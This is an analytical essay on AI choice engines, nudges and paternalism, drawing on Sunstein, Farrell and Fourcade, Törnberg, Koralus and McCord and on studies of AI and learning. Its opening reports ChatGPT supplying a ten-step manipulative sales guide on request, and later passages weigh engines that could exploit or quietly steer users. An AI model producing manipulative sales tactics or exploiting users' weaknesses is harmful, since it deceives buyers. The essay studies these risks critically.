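Sunstein gives more space to designers who want people's money. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and got one with ten steps. In the guide, the seller first shows buyers luxury cars priced well above the target, then quotes the monthly payment instead of the full price and tells them that stock is running out. ChatGPT added remarks on ethics, but Sunstein notes that a seller could easily ignore them. An engine that had learned a buyer's weaknesses could choose the trick most likely to work on her.

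Sunstein asks for several legal protections:

- Governments should update existing consumer-protection rules to cover AI.
- The law might restrict options that are clearly worse than another available option, which economists call dominated options.
- It might also restrict hidden fees and other features that sellers obscure.
- Someone should check every kind of choice architecture for deception and manipulation.

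In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*, Sunstein discussed the case for a right not to be manipulated.

These rules would catch the crudest abuses. They would have more trouble with an engine that compares two decent cars and ranks the one that pays it a commission first. Neither car is dominated and no fee is hidden from the buyer. Unless a regulator banned commissions outright, it would need to know which car was better for the buyer to show that the ranking had cheated her. Other critics would object even to an honest engine. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works, and *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns of the temptation to let such technology rule people.

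### The problem of unbiased preferences

An AI that corrects mistakes has to know which choices are mistakes. Behavioral policy is supposed to serve people's own goals, and according to *Be Happy*, the citizen, not the state, defines what counts as a better choice. But the policy sets out to correct her actual choices, so someone has to work out what she would choose if she were well informed and free from bias. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this step "preference purification" and criticize it. The worry is that people may not have a complete set of unbiased preferences beneath their mistakes for an economist, or an AI, to recover.

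In the car example, the engine favored the efficient car because it discounted fuel savings at 4 percent a year. At 15 percent, the same savings are worth about $1,800, which is less than the $2,000 price difference, so the cheaper car is the better buy. If the buyer owes money on a credit card at 15 percent, she has a good reason to use that rate, and the engine can ask whether she has such a debt.

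But she may have no debts and want the money now, while her children are small. Sunstein defines present bias as an indifference to one's own future that a reasonable discount rate cannot explain, so someone has to decide whether 15 percent is reasonable. The finding that buyers count a dollar of fuel as 16 to 39 cents assumes a 4 percent discount rate, and a higher rate would have made the same buyers look less biased. Sunstein also acknowledges that present bias depends on the philosophical judgment that a person now and the same person years later are a single self.

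Allcott and colleagues faced the same problem in their drinks experiment. To estimate bias, they had to define an unbiased consumer, and they chose someone who knows as much about nutrition as the average dietitian or nutritionist and never feels that they drink too much soda. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different standard and get a different estimate of how much soda is too much.

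Machines face the same difficulty, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her errors. Sunstein concedes that an AI might know too little about a person's tastes and values, citing Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), a book criticizing paternalism that draws on behavioral economics.

The estimated benefits of a rule can depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. The Obama administration estimated that its fuel-economy rules would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, 84 percent of it money that drivers would save on fuel. Drivers could already have bought more efficient cars, so counting those savings as a benefit assumes that they were wrong not to. Sunstein finds the evidence mixed. Some studies show buyers responding closely to gas prices, but in another, many people turned down hybrids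 that would have saved them money, with no obvious reason for preferring the standard model. He still thinks present bias might justify such rules, even though they limit what buyers can choose. He holds a strong presumption in favor of freedom of choice but thinks large enough mistakes can outweigh it.

### What Sunstein can reply

An adviser can recognize many mistakes without knowing all of a person's unbiased preferences. Sunstein discusses an example from the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, in which a woman named Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the box with a pear because she is wrong about its contents. An adviser doesn't need a theory of the good life to tell her to take the other box. Sunstein calls this means paternalism because it helps people reach a goal they already have, whereas ends paternalism would change the goal.

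He also sees the difficulty with this distinction. Norma presumably wants the apple because she wants a good snack, and she wants a good snack as part of a good day or a good life. If her goal is a good life, nearly everything she does is a means to it, so an adviser who promises to respect her ends can still correct almost any choice she makes.

Sunstein therefore proposes a "working presumption". Outsiders should treat people as the best judges of their own good, to the extent that they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. To apply it, he would look at what people choose in better conditions:

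- when they are well informed;
- when they pay attention to everything relevant about the options;
- when they choose actively instead of staying with a default;
- when they choose for the long run, with a realistic view of the facts.

This works fairly well for the car. The engine can tell the buyer that the extra $2,000 will pay for itself in five years and ask what she wants to do. If she still prefers the cheaper car, the engine can help her buy it without deciding whether her impatience is a bias. But used this way, the engine is only giving her information, which even most opponents of paternalism would accept.

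The tests conflict in the smoker's case. She actively chooses to buy cigarettes and may know the risks as well as her doctor does, but her long-run plan is to quit, so the engine still needs a rule for which test matters more.

A person's freedom to refuse an AI's recommendation limits the damage if the rule behind it is wrong. An engine that recommends nicotine patches to a contented smoker wastes a minute of her time, which is far less harmful than what Nyerere's officials did when they pulled down houses. An adviser that people can easily ignore does not need to be right about everyone, and this is Sunstein's best answer to the purification objection.

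It works less well for defaults. Sunstein himself points out that automatic enrollment can harm people who stay in a plan through inertia when they would be better off outside it. Such a default works because people don't act, so the people it affects most are also the least likely to leave when it is wrong for them.

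## The case that machine classification continues high modernism

Russell and Sunstein hope that an AI can avoid the planner's error by knowing each person well. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that companies already know individuals in detail and use that knowledge to classify them, much as officials once did with filing cabinets. Farrell and Fourcade call this high-tech modernism, the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

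On their account, companies sort people into categories and treat them accordingly, as a bureaucracy does. But the categories adjust to people's behavior without anyone giving an order, much as prices do in a market.

### Finer categories for someone else's purpose

Machine learning discards much less information about a person than a tax official who records only that he is married and owns four acres. In Farrell and Fourcade's example, Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and matches them to some of its thousands of film subgenres. Every film a viewer picks can change her place in this scheme, and enough unusual choices could in principle create a new group for people like her.

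The groups may also come from the data instead of an official's idea of what matters. In supervised learning, people label some examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, and the program learns to label new cases. In unsupervised learning, the program groups similar cases without such labels. Scott complained that officials forced places to match a simplified picture. A system that updates its picture whenever people's behavior changes seems to do the opposite.

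Farrell and Fourcade answer that the people being classified still have no say in what the categories are for. A company chooses an objective function, the quantity its system is built to maximize. Social media companies choose engagement, measured by behavior such as clicks and viewing time, while Amazon cares more about sales. Similarly, grain buyers in older markets drew up categories that favored themselves over farmers. Finer categories would have described the grain better but could still have favored the buyers.

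This is a real continuity with the first of Scott's four conditions, the administrative ordering of society. The second, high-modernist ideology, is harder to find. Nyerere's officials had firm ideas about where people should live and what they should plant. Netflix presumably doesn't mind whether a viewer prefers documentaries or romances, as long as she keeps subscribing. The designers of an AI built to improve people's lives would be closer to the planners than Netflix is, because they would need some view of what counts as an improvement.

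### Visible and hidden feedback

Farrell and Fourcade's central contrast concerns what happens after someone has put a person in a category. Under a bureaucracy, it can go like this:

1. An office assigns a woman to a category, and she finds out which one.
2. She compares it with what she knows about herself.
3. She may grow into the description, or she may dispute the category's definition, its boundaries or her place in it.
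4. Officials may revise the category in response.

They take this partly from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who calls such classifications "interactive" because people who know about them can change in response.

Machine learning replaces this with a closed loop:

1. The system assigns her to a category without telling her.
2. It shows her something, such as a film or an advertisement.
3. It records what she does.
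4. It updates her category and starts again.

Her reactions change the categories in both cases. But in the closed loop she reacts only to the film or the advertisement, so she never gets to say what she thinks of the category.

Learning the category might not help her much either. People who are married or Irish can recognize others in their group, but a cluster of people with similar scrolling habits has no name, and the specialists who built the system often cannot explain it. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that this makes it harder for people to see what they share with others in the same position. This is relevant to Scott's fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist. The villagers of Songea could form an association because they knew they all faced the same tobacco order.

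The loop also lets a company present the result as the customer's own wish, since everything the system shows her follows from something she did. *Complex Control and the Governmentality of Digital Platforms* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2020) discusses an account of Netflix users who filled their queues with serious foreign films and war documentaries, then a few days later watched comedies and romances as usual. According to that account, these people were lying to themselves and their viewing showed the truth. Törnberg and Uitermark disagree. They see a struggle between who someone wants to be and what she feels like doing now, and regard both as parts of her true self. A service that learns only from her viewing therefore favors one side of the struggle, as a machine would if it learned what the smoker wants only from her purchases.

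The closed loop has almost the same steps as Russell's assistance game, except that the company's system is rewarded for raising its objective function, whether or not that suits her. Her reactions help the system pursue its goal better, but they give it no sign that the goal is wrong. So learning from feedback is not enough to show that an AI avoids the planners' failure to correct themselves.

An assistant that people talk to could open the loop to some correction. A user can ask what it has assumed about her and tell it if the assumption is wrong, which a Netflix viewer cannot easily do. But she would still have no say over what the company had trained it to achieve.

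### From redlining to credit scores

Farrell and Fourcade use the history of credit in the United States to show what changes when categories are hidden. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by broad characteristics such as race, gender and marital status. They also practiced redlining, refusing loans to whole neighborhoods, most of them poor and Black, a pattern anyone could see on a map. Techniques for scoring individual risk flourished only after the law explicitly forbade discrimination by category.

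A defender of scoring can point to a large gain in accuracy. Suppose a lender redlines a neighborhood of 100 families, 80 of whom would repay a loan. It refuses all 100 and so misjudges 80 of them. It then switches to a score that is right about nine in ten families, whether or not they would repay:

| | Would repay (80) | Would not repay (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Redlining | 0 accepted, 80 refused | 0 accepted, 20 refused |
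| Individual score | 72 accepted, 8 refused | 2 accepted, 18 refused |

The numbers are invented, but if real scores work anything like this, mistakes fall from 80 to 10 and another 72 reliable families get a loan. That would be an important change for those families.

Families that the score misjudges have more trouble recognizing the error than those that the map misjudged. Under redlining, 80 reliable families had the same complaint and the same evidence. The score refuses 26 families individually, and the 8 who would have repaid cannot tell that they were refused by mistake. If all eight earn their living from irregular work that the score undervalues, possibly nobody will notice.

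Machine learning makes this worse by drawing on weaker signals. Farrell and Fourcade mention lenders that use the average battery level of an applicant's phone to predict whether she will repay. A refused applicant is unlikely to guess this. If she did, she could keep her phone charged, so the lender has a reason to keep the signal secret even if it has nothing shameful to hide.

They also warn that behavioral scores do not eliminate racial disparities and can make them harder to see. This is plausible because a score that leaves out race can still use facts that differ by race because of past discrimination. But they do not compare the size of the disparities, or the number of mistakes, before and after scoring. Their example is evidence that people find scores harder to contest, but it is weaker evidence that scoring leads to worse treatment.

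Visibility was not a quick remedy either. Lenders kept redlining even though anyone could see it, and Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints, especially from marginalized groups. The farmers whom Tanzanian officials moved also knew what was wrong with the new villages. People can argue against a category they can see, but they need some power to make anyone listen.

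William Janeway, an investor and economics writer affiliated with Cambridge University, questions whether the scores deserve so much trust. In *High-Tech Modernism* (2023), a published comment on the essay, he points out that the number of correlations in a dataset grows very quickly as the data grow, and that it becomes harder to pick out the ones that reflect a cause. For example, if a lender tests 1,000 traits unrelated to repayment and keeps any whose apparent link would arise by chance one time in twenty, it will keep about 50. Checking those against new borrowers would remove most of them. Janeway also quotes the technology critic Maciej Cegłowski, who said that "Machine learning is money laundering for bias." A pattern produced by past discrimination would probably turn up again among new borrowers, so the check would not remove it.

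Janeway's doubts weaken the claim that finer categories reduce errors, but they also weaken part of the case against high-tech modernism, because a system that misclassifies people will also be worse at steering them.

### Surroundings that adjust to each person

Classification can shape what people do as well as what they receive. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung describes how this happens through "hypernudges", nudges that a computer system keeps adjusting to each person. She starts from the idea that any system of control has three parts, which gather information, set a standard and change behavior to meet it.

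A speed hump is a simple physical nudge. Drivers can go over it fast if they don't mind the jolt, but its designers fixed the standard when they built it, so it slows ambulances as much as anyone else. Google Maps is more flexible. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, the app uses live traffic data to work out a new route from where she is. Yeung accepts that flexible nudges like this avoid the errors of blunt ones.

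Hypernudges adjust to each person's behavior and surroundings and to trends across all users. The data also go back to the designer, who can store them and use them for other purposes.

This complicates Sunstein's best defense of AI advice, which is that people can ignore it. Walking past a salad placed at the front of a cafeteria counter doesn't change the nudge, but ignoring a hypernudge gives the system data for its next attempt. People can still refuse, but they may have to do so repeatedly, against suggestions that improve with each refusal.

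Scale also matters. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people. The company claimed that these users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that they could not reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook probably hadn't thought of it either when it wrote the terms.

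She doubts that consent can solve the problem more generally. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. And even someone who knowingly agrees to share her data has not thereby agreed to let a company deceive her. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently so that more people will choose it. The sign might deal with the deception but would probably also make the nudge less effective.

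Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful. She explains how they might work but does not measure how much more they change behavior than simpler nudges, such as speed humps or the placement of salads. Farrell and Fourcade are more cautious, saying that companies' attempts to manipulate people's wants might or might not succeed. They worry more that people will come to see this way of organizing knowledge as essential to their freedom, and so will not ask who set it up.

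### Control without a master plan

*Seeing Like a Platform* (2025), by Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark, argues that control does not require a design for the finished society. High-modernist planners had such a design, for example a map of the new village, but most platform companies have nothing like it. The book's title adapts Scott's. Hendrix (2025) interviewed Törnberg about the book in a piece also titled *'Seeing Like a Platform'*.

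Törnberg distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A car is complicated because an engineer can take it apart, learn what each piece does and design the whole from above. An ant colony is complex. One ant on its own walks in circles, but thousands together produce an order that no ant planned and that is hard to predict from studying a single ant. The planners Scott described treated society as complicated, like a car. In Törnberg's view, critics like Scott helped popularize the idea of society as complex, and platform companies now organize much of social life around that idea.

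A company can control a complex system by setting the conditions under which people interact. In their earlier article, Törnberg and Uitermark write that a user chooses freely from a menu, but the platform decides the items and their order.

Uber, for example, can coordinate rides without a timetable telling each driver where to be at six o'clock. According to Törnberg's *How platforms govern* (2023), it sets base fares, limits drivers' ability to turn down offers and uses ratings to nudge drivers and passengers toward certain behavior. It has also shown "phantom cabs" to make the supply look larger than it was, and it tests its methods on users and adjusts them. The pattern of rides then emerges from many individual decisions, and it can look as if nobody arranged it.

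Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a personal agent, with no single system in charge. Törnberg and Uitermark opened their 2020 article with a similar claim of his, that platforms like Facebook had "decentralized power by putting it directly into people's hands". If billions of agents have to find one another, bargain and settle disputes on one company's network, that company could influence the results without giving any agent an order.

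The argument has a weakness, since every market and club has rules that shape what its members do. If setting rules counts as control, almost everyone controls someone. Törnberg himself cites Wikipedia favorably, which people often praise as self-organizing. He told Hendrix that it works because it has a good deal of bureaucracy and top-down control, and that these rules allow it to be democratic. He must therefore be objecting to the purposes that platform rules serve and to users' lack of influence over them.

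He also says that platform companies mostly pursue data and attention, and do not necessarily care how this affects politics or social life. If so, those effects are more like factory pollution than a planned village. People may have good reason to want them stopped, but "control" is a misleading word for harm that nobody intended. The word fits Uber better, because Uber designs its rules to make drivers behave in particular ways.

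### How far companies resemble states

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that Scott's third condition was a state willing and able to use force. A company such as Netflix may want to change people's lives, but it ordinarily has no police to compel them.

Törnberg replies that platforms can threaten to exclude people. How much this threat matters depends on what a person would lose. An expelled driver may lose her income, and a family that cannot get credit may be unable to buy a home, while a viewer who loses Netflix can watch something else. Exclusion is much less violent than police pulling down houses, but Tanzania's officials also used this kind of threat when they threatened to withhold famine relief.

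The objection also assumes that companies and the state remain separate. Janeway observes that Farrell and Fourcade seem to have the capitalist West in mind, and that high-tech modernism in China or Russia would look different. Nothing in the technology prevents a government from using machine classification and enforcing the results with its police.

Another objection is that dissatisfied customers can leave. The legal scholar Eric Goldman argued in 2006 that people need not worry about slanted search results because competing search engines would emerge to serve them better. Yeung replies that users can hardly notice what a search engine has left out, so they may never learn that they have a reason to switch. A few very large companies also dominate these markets.

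Törnberg adds that platforms benefit from network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Someone who leaves a network that all her friends use loses contact with them there, while the company loses one user among billions. Leaving is easier when the service's value does not depend on other users, as with a film service. It is hardest for people who were never really customers of the system that classifies them. A loan applicant, for example, can try another lender, but she will probably get the same answer if the lenders all use similar scores.

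People can also respond politically. Janeway wonders whether society is already mobilizing against high-tech modernism. The economic anthropologist Karl Polanyi called this kind of response a "double movement", in which the expansion of markets provokes demands for protection from them. Janeway mentions Uber's and Airbnb's trouble with local regulation, the revival of antitrust law and challenges to algorithms that influence parole and sentencing. But he seems doubtful, concluding that it would be "pretty to think so". Törnberg is less hopeful about platform workers, who have more difficulty acting together because some platforms make them compete and design interfaces that stop them from communicating.

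Laws can make some hidden categories visible again. Farrell and Fourcade cite the European Commission's proposal to require frequent human review of high-risk algorithms, including those for credit scoring. A reviewer who had to justify a refusal would give the applicant something to dispute, if the reviewer could understand the score. The proposal has since become law, but the European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

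## The case that good guidance weakens self-rule

Much of Farrell and Fourcade's criticism would not apply to a company that built its system honestly, for the good of its users. Some critics of choice engines think such a system would bring a different danger if it succeeded. People stay alert to advice that is often wrong or self-serving, but they have little reason to question advice that nearly always works out, so they may gradually stop judging for themselves.

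### Mill and Tocqueville on unused judgment

Sunstein takes from Mill the argument that outsiders know too little to interfere well. *On Liberty* (1859) also contains another argument, which would hold even if outsiders knew everything. Mill thought that people develop perception, judgment and moral preference only by making choices. He compared these abilities to muscles, which are "improved only by being used." Someone who simply follows custom gets no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best.

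On this view, a woman who accepts a choice engine's recommendation may end up with a better car but be no better at choosing the next one. Sunstein knows this side of Mill. In its reply to him, Cosmos Institute quotes his remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and complains that he then addresses only the epistemic argument.

At the end of *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagines a society under a mild, far-seeing power that looks after people's pleasures and watches over their fate. This power resembles a parent's, except that parents prepare children to manage without them, while it keeps people in childhood for good. "It does not destroy, it prevents things from being born", he writes. People's failure to develop good judgment is much harder to see than the damage Tanzanian officials did when they pulled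 down houses.

### Koralus on guidance for every decision

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus expects modern life to present more choices than people can handle alone. He does not advise them to avoid AI, because those who refuse its help may become ineffective, especially if their competitors accept it. But accepting it risks what he calls "autocomplete for life".

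Koralus argues that older nudges affected a few decisions, such as whether to join a pension plan, while an assistant that people consult about everything could steer all their decisions. He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. A system involved in most of their decisions could therefore shape the criteria they use, including the criteria for deciding whether to keep using it.

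Guidance can also limit learning by trial. Any nudge depends on a model of how the world works and where each action is likely to lead. If an assistant screens out options that look bad under its model, people have less chance to try them, or even to think them through, and so less chance to discover that the model was wrong.

Koralus illustrates this with pensions. Until the 1990s, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension that required almost no decisions from them, so it made sense to take whatever the employer offered. Then governments and employers changed the system, and the same habit left people unprepared. Automatic enrollment helps them by putting their savings into index funds, which track a whole market. But it gives them no practice in planning, which they would need if conditions changed again. As an illustration rather than a forecast, he suggests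 that privately owned AI companies might one day take most of the economy's profits, which index funds could not capture.

Koralus values markets and science because many people try different things in them and correct one another. He writes, "The seed corn counts for more than the harvest." Designers could instead let an AI revise its own model and values as the world changes, but he thinks people would then give up even more control. An AI that learned from millions of users might well adapt faster than any of them could alone, but the users would still not have learned anything themselves, which was Mill's concern.

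Finally, Koralus argues that personalization makes it harder for people to object together. If one neighbor sees warnings about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to bring to a public debate. If an AI nudged everyone differently, all they would have in common might be a notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

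Farrell and Fourcade worried about categories that people cannot see. Koralus's point applies even to visible nudges, because a woman could know exactly how her assistant had steered her without knowing what it was doing to her neighbor.

The loss would be partial, since neighbors can compare notes and researchers can set up test accounts to look for patterns. But someone first has to suspect a pattern. Koralus also assumes that personalized nudges need considerable central control, because he doubts that anyone would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings. A smoker who wanted to quit might buy one, though.

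### McCord on agency and self-rule

Brendan McCord's 2026 reply to Sunstein for Cosmos Institute depends on a distinction between agency, the power to get what one wants, and self-rule, authorship of the standards by which one judges one's options. Sunstein asks whether an engine improves people's welfare and whether it leaves them free to refuse. McCord thinks that both questions concern agency, and that an engine could pass both tests while weakening self-rule.

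Suppose the woman buying a car starts with only a vague idea of what matters to her, and the engine ranks cars mainly by lifetime cost. She buys the top-ranked car and is pleased with it. When she later chooses a kitchen or a holiday, she again starts with lifetime cost, because she now thinks that is how to choose sensibly. She still has all her options, but she has adopted the engine's standard for comparing them.

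McCord calls this "constitutional drift", the gradual transfer of priority-setting from a person to a system. To the person, it feels like becoming more rational. He also thinks it reinforces itself, which some invented numbers can show:

1. She chooses well seven times in ten, and the engine eight times in ten, so she sensibly follows the engine.
2. After years without practice, she would choose well only five times in ten.
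3. She now has a stronger reason to follow the engine, and gets even less practice.

Eight in ten of her choices are still good, so judged by results, nothing has gone wrong. The loss appears only if the engine fails or its owner turns it against her. McCord argues that people who have trusted a good engine for years will be the least able to notice when one starts to exploit them.

This account has two weak points. If a woman and her engine agree more each year, she may have adopted its standards, or it may have learned hers. The numbers also depend on the assumption that judgment declines without use, and McCord cites three studies as early evidence that it does.

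### Evidence on lost skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how the researchers assigned classes to practice mathematics with textbooks and notes alone, with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

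McCord correctly reports that students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice and 17 percent lower on the exam than students without AI. On a 100-point scale, those differences are about 14 points and 5 points. But he leaves out that students with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The trial does support his claim that people misjudge how help affects them, because students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

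McCord gets a figure wrong in the second study. He says experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI while believing they were 24 percent faster, a gap of 43 percentage points. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks. The 24 percent was their forecast before they started. Afterwards they estimated that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, so the gap was 39 points. More importantly, the trial measured how fast people worked with AI, not whether they had lost any ability to work without it.

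Later results also weaken the finding that AI slowed them down. METR (2026), the research organization behind the trial, ran a new one with more recent tools. With AI, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks and 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now but considers its data weak, partly because 30 to 50 percent of developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This reluctance might be the dependence McCord fears, or an ordinary dislike of slower tools.

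The third study, by Fernandes and colleagues, is also about self-assessment. According to McCord, it found that people with more AI literacy judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. That would make it harder for them to notice a loss of skill, but the study does not show that they had lost any.

Newer experiments measure unaided performance directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked alone. After a few minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

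The first experiment may exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested participants before the AI became available, and the gap shrank.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and about three quarters of their advantage remained a week later.

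| Trial | Help during practice | Unaided score, AI group | Unaided score, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | 27% | 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints without answers | 32% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (first experiment) | Answers on request | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | Answers on request | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answers on request | 76% | 89% |
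| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI tool | 63% | 56% |

Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations, more than the 0.10 they cite as typical for educational programs. Results varied widely, and the losses often came where AI could do the practice for the learner.

How people used the AI seems to explain part of the difference. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of participants with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group that never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed, though their starting scores were similar. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them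 produced slightly better essays at first but lost that advantage once they had to write alone. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier studies, warns that chatbots without educational safeguards can harm critical thinking.

Most of this evidence shows people learning less than they could have, but McCord claims that they lose judgment they already had. A study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, comes closer to his claim. Contractor and Reyes describe its results as consistent with doctors losing skill after routinely using AI. But the study was observational, so something else might have caused the decline.

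All these tasks also have fairly clear standards of success, and a person can forget how to add fractions without losing her sense of what she wants from life. Persistence is closer to what Mill had in mind. Liu and colleagues let participants skip problems without penalty. In the first experiment, those who had used AI skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for the others. The rates were 8 and 1 percent in the reading experiment, and 10 and 7 percent in the second fractions experiment, where the difference could easily have been chance. Someone who gives up sooner on a fraction might also give up sooner on a hard decision about her career. However, the sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and the tests came immediately afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

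McCord also predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will use engines as tools while others hand over their judgment. At Middlebury, the gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and test scores, which fits his prediction. Bastani and colleagues found little or no sign of differences between groups of students.

### Replies about delegation

People delegated decisions long before AI. The captain in Scott's example hands the ship to a harbor pilot, and nobody thinks less of the captain for it. Mill was criticizing people who already followed custom, so an engine may often replace habit rather than careful thought. A man who always buys the make of car his father drove loses little practice in judgment by asking an engine instead.

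McCord could answer that a captain who relies on a pilot's skill still chooses the port, whereas an engine that ranks careers may influence what a person thinks a career is for. This objection would not apply to a great deal of delegation, including most of what people now ask of doctors and mechanics.

People can also exercise self-rule by choosing to delegate, and Koralus's theory helps explain why. He thinks a judgment belongs to a person if it would survive the questions she ought to consider, even if she never considers them. If she stocks her fridge with care, she can eat whatever is in it without thinking about nutrition every evening, but if it contains mostly cake and champagne, her easiest choice is one she would reject on reflection. By the same reasoning, a woman who tells her assistant to order cheap groceries with little sugar has set the standard herself, and she doesn't lose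 her self-rule by letting it choose which beans to buy.

Koralus adds that reason does not require people to keep looking for something better. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, need not wonder whether there are better friends at another table.

This reply becomes less secure over time, because after ten years the woman who reviews her instructions may be using standards that the assistant helped to form. But parents, teachers and spouses also shape people's standards, and few would say that this alone destroys self-rule. Tocqueville's comparison with parents suggests a better test, which is whether the influence leaves her more able to manage without it.

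Another reply is that delegation frees attention for things that matter more. The Middlebury experiment offers some support. Access to AI did not change how long students spent learning, but they spent 12 percent less time on writing and 10 percent more on reading and searching for information. Yet people may not spend the freed time on anything more important. Bastani and colleagues report that the message students most often sent to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", although the exam counted toward their grades.

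### An AI that asks questions

Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor has opinions but does not try to win the student over. She makes sure the student has faced the main questions and accepts that he may answer them differently. Such an assistant might ask a car buyer how long she expects to keep the car and what else she would do with the extra $2,000, but it would not pick a car as "Best For You". If her answers change her mind, Koralus would regard the new judgment as her own, no matter who thought of the questions.

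Koralus acknowledges that questions can also manipulate people. In his example, a hurried customer is about to order fish and vegetables, which he would still choose after careful thought. Then the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and he orders that for fear of missing out. Koralus therefore wants a truth-seeking system that helps users reach judgments that withstand further questions. It would draw on "inquiry complexes", structured sets of questions that communities develop over time and users can choose between. Users would also own the system and control its settings, and their deliberations would stay private.

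This gives an AI's designers less influence, but they keep some. An assistant could ask the car buyer how she will feel about her fuel bills in five years, or what the money would mean to her while her children are small. Both questions are honest, but they favor different cars. Koralus admits that a tutor's own view affects which questions she raises. Letting users choose the question sets would help those who bothered to choose, but many would probably keep the default.

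The tutoring version in the Turkish trial is the closest thing to a test, and its results were modest. It avoided the learning loss seen with the plain chatbot, but students learned no more than they did from textbooks, though they thought they had done better. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying answers did more harm than the chatbot's errors, so withholding answers probably helped. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can help students manage their own learning if it withholds answers and prompts them to reflect. But a mathematics tutor can be given the correct answers, whereas neither a person deciding whether to move to another city nor her assistant can look up the right choice.

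People would also have to want an assistant like this. Liu and colleagues consider Socratic AI worth studying but expect it to be a "band-aid", because people would still be tempted to let AI do the work. Koralus wants assistants to compete in an open market, partly on ease of use. In that market, an assistant that keeps asking questions could easily lose customers to one that simply answers. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure students did not open any other website.

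## The case that control, plurality and exit decide the outcome

The researchers assigned each class of Turkish students a version of the tutor, and the students could not switch. Some writers think such facts matter more than how well an AI knows its user. In their view, personalization by itself neither fixes the planners' error nor repeats it, and the outcome depends on who sets the system's goals, whether people have other providers to choose from, and whether they can leave.

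Songea fits this view well, since the trouble there began when officials took over decisions that the villagers had been making for themselves.

### Flourishing on the user's own terms

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, apply this view to AI in detail. The sixteen authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they say the views are their own. They think AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm, so a system can pass many safety checks and still flatter or distract its users. They want developers to also build AI that supports flourishing, which in the research they draw on includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

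A company that took up this proposal could easily end up prescribing how people should live. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore say that support for flourishing must be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what the system should help them achieve. They distinguish two cases:

- In consented guidance, a user authorizes the system to help her act in line with her own longer-term goals.
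- In technocratic imposition, someone else defines those goals for her or enforces them.

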